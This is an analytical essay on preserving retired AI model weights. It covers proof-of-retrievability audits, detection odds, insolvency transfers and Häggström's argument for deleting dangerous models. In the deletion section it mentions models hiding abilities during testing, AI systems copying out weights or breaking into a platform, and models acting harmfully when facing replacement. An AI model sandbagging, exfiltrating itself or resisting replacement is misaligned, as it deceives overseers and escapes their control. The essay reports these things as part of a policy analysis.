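Juels and Kaliski, in *PORs*, introduced proofs of retrievability in 2007. They had in mind a customer who stores a file with an online archive and wants to check, without downloading it, that the archive still has all of it. A second group developed a similar method at about the same time. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues describe a version that would work like this for model weights:

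1. An auditor visits the developer and splits the file into small blocks of, say, 4 kilobytes. The auditor's software uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block, which serves as its fingerprint. The tags stay with the file, and the auditor keeps the key.
2. Some months later, the auditor picks a few hundred blocks at random and tells the developer which ones.
3. The developer's computer reads those blocks and their tags and combines them into one short answer.
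4. The auditor checks the answer with the key. A developer that had lost any of the chosen blocks would have practically no chance of producing a valid answer.

In Ateniese and colleagues' example, the question is 168 bytes and the answer is 148. Somebody could carry messages that short on a sheet of paper to and from a disconnected machine, so the developer wouldn't have to put its backup on a network. The tags take more space and, with blocks of this size, would add about 64 gigabytes to a 2-terabyte model.

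In both papers, the customer prepares the file and the storage company has to prove that it kept it. An AI developer would both own the file and have to prove that it kept it. If the developer computed the tags itself, it would know the secret key, and it could then delete the weights and make up valid answers indefinitely. Somebody else therefore has to prepare the file, on a machine that hides the key from the developer. To do this, an auditor's software has to read all the weights once, which creates a small risk of theft. The auditor can create the key before the visit, so no data needs to leave the building.

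Ateniese and colleagues also describe a public version that lets anyone question the developer and check the answer. It is less private because each answer contains a weighted sum of the chosen blocks and is slightly larger than one block. Someone who collected enough of these sums could work out the blocks. The developer would therefore need to limit the number of questions, though answering one a month would reveal almost nothing.

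### How many blocks to check

If a share *e* of the blocks is missing and the auditor checks *c* blocks at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is:

1 − (1 − *e*)ᶜ

If 1% of the blocks are missing, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a block that is still there. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of detecting the loss. With 460 checks, that chance rises to about 99%. The formula doesn't include the size of the file, so 460 checks work about as well for a 2-terabyte model as for a 4-gigabyte one.

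| Share of blocks missing | 100 checks | 300 checks | 460 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 37% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Small losses are much harder to find this way. Repeating the test helps. With 460 new random checks every month, an auditor would have a 99.6% chance of noticing within a year that 0.1% of the blocks were gone. But if a 2-terabyte file had lost a single block, one round of 460 checks would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of detecting the loss.

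Juels and Kaliski deal with this by adding spare data from which the owner can rebuild a limited number of missing blocks. Any loss is then either small enough to repair or large enough to detect. Their own test instead hides random check values, called sentinels, among the encrypted blocks, so that a dishonest archive can't tell which parts it could delete without being caught. They estimate that the spare data and sentinels together might make a large file about 15% bigger, which would be 300 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model.

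For retired models, a simpler method that Juels and Kaliski reject might be good enough. The auditor computes a fingerprint of the whole file with a secret key and keeps both. To test the developer, the auditor reveals the key and asks for the fingerprint. This would reveal even a single changed bit. Each key works only once, and the developer has to read the entire file for every test, which would be a heavy burden for a company that stores millions of files for customers. But an AI developer might have fifty retired models, and reading 2 terabytes from an ordinary hard drive takes about three hours. The auditor could prepare fifty keys and fingerprints in advance, enough for one test a year for fifty years.

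### What a valid answer leaves open

A developer could pass every test with a worthless file. Ateniese and colleagues point out that if all the blocks in a file are identical, a company can store it in little more space than one block takes up. A developer that registered a file of zeros could therefore keep passing the tests indefinitely while storing almost nothing. More plausibly, it might register a compressed version of the model, or an earlier version that the public never used.

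A developer could pass a proof of retention and still be unable to use the weights. If it encrypted the weights before registering them and then lost the key, it would pass because it would still have every encrypted block. It would also pass if it had lost the tokenizer or no longer had a machine that could run the code.

The tests don't show how many copies there are either. A developer whose last backup has just failed gives the same answers as one with three good backups. *Efficient Publicly Verifiable Proofs of Data Replication and Retrievability* (Gritti and Li, 2022) describes a stronger kind of proof that also covers a file's replicas. A test can detect a loss but can't prevent one. If the developer fails a test in June, the model is probably already gone, and nobody can bring it back.

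Proof of retention does not guarantee access. Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that an archive "can refuse to release" a file after passing the test. A developer could regularly prove that it still had a model while refusing every researcher who asked to use it.

### Certificates and reruns

An auditor could establish that the registered file is the deployed model, but this is easy only while the model is in service. The auditor would send the same thousand questions to the public service through an ordinary customer account and to the registered file on the developer's machines. If the answers matched closely, allowing for differences in hardware, the auditor would sign a certificate naming the file's fingerprint. After the model is withdrawn, the auditor could compare the file only with old transcripts, so the auditor should sign the certificate before then.

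The auditor should keep those questions and answers. Once a year, the developer could load the model and run a hundred of the questions through it again. This would reveal a lost encryption key or broken software, which the cryptographic test would miss.

If the developer can load the model for an auditor, it can also load it for researchers. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz explains that this costs more than storage because engineers have to keep the old model compatible with the developer's current systems. The developer must also either start the model for each request, which is slow and expensive, or keep it running all the time. He doesn't know how much this would cost, but he expects it to be cheaper if users accept worse performance and more inconvenience. He thinks continued access to the major models would be worth paying for.

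Researchers repeating an experiment can usually wait, so the developer could collect their requests and run the model for one week every three months. A 2-terabyte model needs 25 chips. Assuming each chip costs $3 an hour, running the model four weeks a year would cost about $50,000, compared with about $657,000 for running it all year. The weights would also be offline for about eleven months of the year.

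To check that the developer had used the old model, a researcher could include some questions whose answers she had recorded before the withdrawal, without telling the developer which ones. This works best if researchers save their transcripts while the model is still available.

Reruns could include white-box experiments if the developer set up a research enclave on its own machines. The enclave would provide most of what an archive offers without a second copy. The main drawback is that the developer could refuse embarrassing experiments, unless a contract left the decision to an independent panel.

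### If the developer fails or changes its mind

A valid proof of retention in September doesn't guarantee that the developer will still want to keep the model in October. AI companies revise their policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had gone through nine versions by July 2026, less than three years after the first. In the current version, the company acknowledges that it used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and that it has changed this approach. There may be good reasons for the change, but a researcher who depends on a voluntary promise to preserve a model should expect that promise to change too.

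A contract would be harder to abandon. It could require the developer to give a year's public notice before deleting a model, so that other organisations had time to object or offer to take it.

Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does, so insolvency needs its own arrangement. Mowshowitz suggests that a developer could commit to having others take over the weights if it becomes insolvent, and keep them until they are safe to release. No additional copy would exist before the insolvency. A developer with a 3% chance of failing each year would have a 74% chance of surviving the first ten years, during which nobody else would receive the weights.

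A failing company may be unable to carry out the transfer. It might have dismissed its security staff and stopped paying for storage months before a court declared it insolvent. Creditors might also argue that the weights were valuable property and that the company had no right to give them away. The agreement should take effect at an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed payment for storage. The developer should set aside money for the successor, and the successor should have suitable machines ready. A library that took a model in an emergency without having prepared for it could leave previously well-protected weights poorly protected within a week.

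This risk would be smaller if the successor already held an encrypted file and other people each held part of the key, but that would partly reintroduce the additional copy the arrangement was meant to avoid.

### Häggström's case for deletion

These measures all assume that somebody should keep the model. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström questions that assumption. He accepts that Anthropic had considerable reasons for promising to preserve its models, but he asks what the company should do if it discovered, some time after releasing a model, that the model was extremely good at something like designing biological weapons.

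He considers this plausible because tests before a release are unreliable. A capable model may hide its abilities during testing, and users have repeatedly found new abilities in models months after release. If the danger were severe enough, he argues, keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Anthropic should then break its promise, and since it could have foreseen such a case, it shouldn't have made the promise.

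A stored file can't copy itself, so the threat from AI would have to come from a running copy or from another model with access to the developer's systems. The second possibility seems less far-fetched now than it might have when Häggström was writing in 2025, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Anthropic's preservation promise could conflict with version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force when it made the promise. Under that policy, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could immediately provide, the company would first try temporary measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If those weren't good enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights", though it expected that this would rarely be necessary. The promise made no exception for such deletions. In February, Anthropic (2026)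 replaced version 2.2 with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite.

A reader of Häggström's essay replied that the developer could keep the dangerous model in a disconnected, maximum-security facility, where safety researchers could study how it had become dangerous, and delete it on a fixed date. This would preserve the most useful evidence for a while. But every study session would expose the weights again, and there would be pressure to postpone the deletion because some researcher would nearly always want to run another experiment.

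Another reply concerns the AI systems themselves, some of which had behaved harmfully in Anthropic's tests when they faced replacement. *Model weight preservation* considers the argument that an unbreakable promise might make it easier to make deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, but finds Häggström's concern "fairly compelling" and doubts that anyone would believe an absolute promise. A promise with stated safety exceptions would be more credible. Häggström rejects the whole line of reasoning because he thinks people should never have deployed an AI system if they need a policy to avoid provoking it.

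Deletion may also reduce risk less than it seems to. The developer would still have the training data and methods, and its next model might well have the same dangerous ability. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, or a thief already has this one, deleting the file does very little good. Deletion is most useful when the ability is rare and the developer can avoid reproducing it.

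It is probably best to allow deletion as an exception, under conditions set in advance. The developer would take a model it considered dangerous offline at once, but could delete it only after an outside body confirmed the danger. Otherwise a developer could call a model dangerous to destroy evidence of its own negligence. The outside body could watch the deletion, but it couldn't be certain that no copy survived. Proof of retrievability can't confirm deletion, because a developer that still has the file can fail the test on purpose.

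### One copy, two copies or none

Häggström's argument applies to every copy, including the developer's own. In the earlier illustration, a retired model had a 10% chance of theft over ten years if only the developer held it, and an 18% chance if a well-defended archive also held a copy. If a regulator rejects the archive because a theft could kill millions of people and 18% is far too high, it is hard to see how 10% could be acceptable for the same model. Someone who wants the developer to keep the model must believe either that the developer can reduce the risk far below 10% or that keeping the model has a very large benefit.

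For less dangerous models, the risk of losing the file matters more. Ateniese and colleagues mention management errors, hardware failures and mistakes during moves to new storage systems as causes of accidental loss. The table below is based on invented figures. Each custodian has a 3% chance each year of failing or losing the file, independently of any other custodian. For the transfer on insolvency, company failure accounts for two of those three percentage points, and the transfer succeeds half the time. "One copy" means everything under a single custodian's control, including its backups.

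| Arrangement | At least one theft in ten years | Model lost within ten years | Research use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, with the developer | 10% | 26% | Whatever the developer allows |
| One copy, which passes to a successor on insolvency | About 10% | 18% | Whatever the current holder allows |
| A second copy, in a well-defended archive | 18% | 7%, or 1% if the custodians replace a lost copy within a year | Experiments that don't depend on the developer's goodwill |
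| Deletion | None, unless a thief already has the weights | 100% | Old transcripts and published results only |

Proof of retrievability doesn't change any of the figures for one copy. It could indirectly reduce the risk of loss if the developer took more care to avoid failing a public test. It is more useful when there are two copies, because the 1% figure depends on someone noticing the loss of one copy while the other still exists.

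On these figures, a second copy adds nearly 9 percentage points to the risk of theft and removes about 25 points from the risk of loss. If the copy serves only as insurance, it is worth keeping when a theft would do less than about three times as much harm as losing the model. The earlier limit was twelve times because it also counted all the research the archive made possible. The lower limit applies if the developer already runs white-box experiments for outsiders on fair terms. If the developer refuses to run them, the archive's research counts in full and the higher limit applies.
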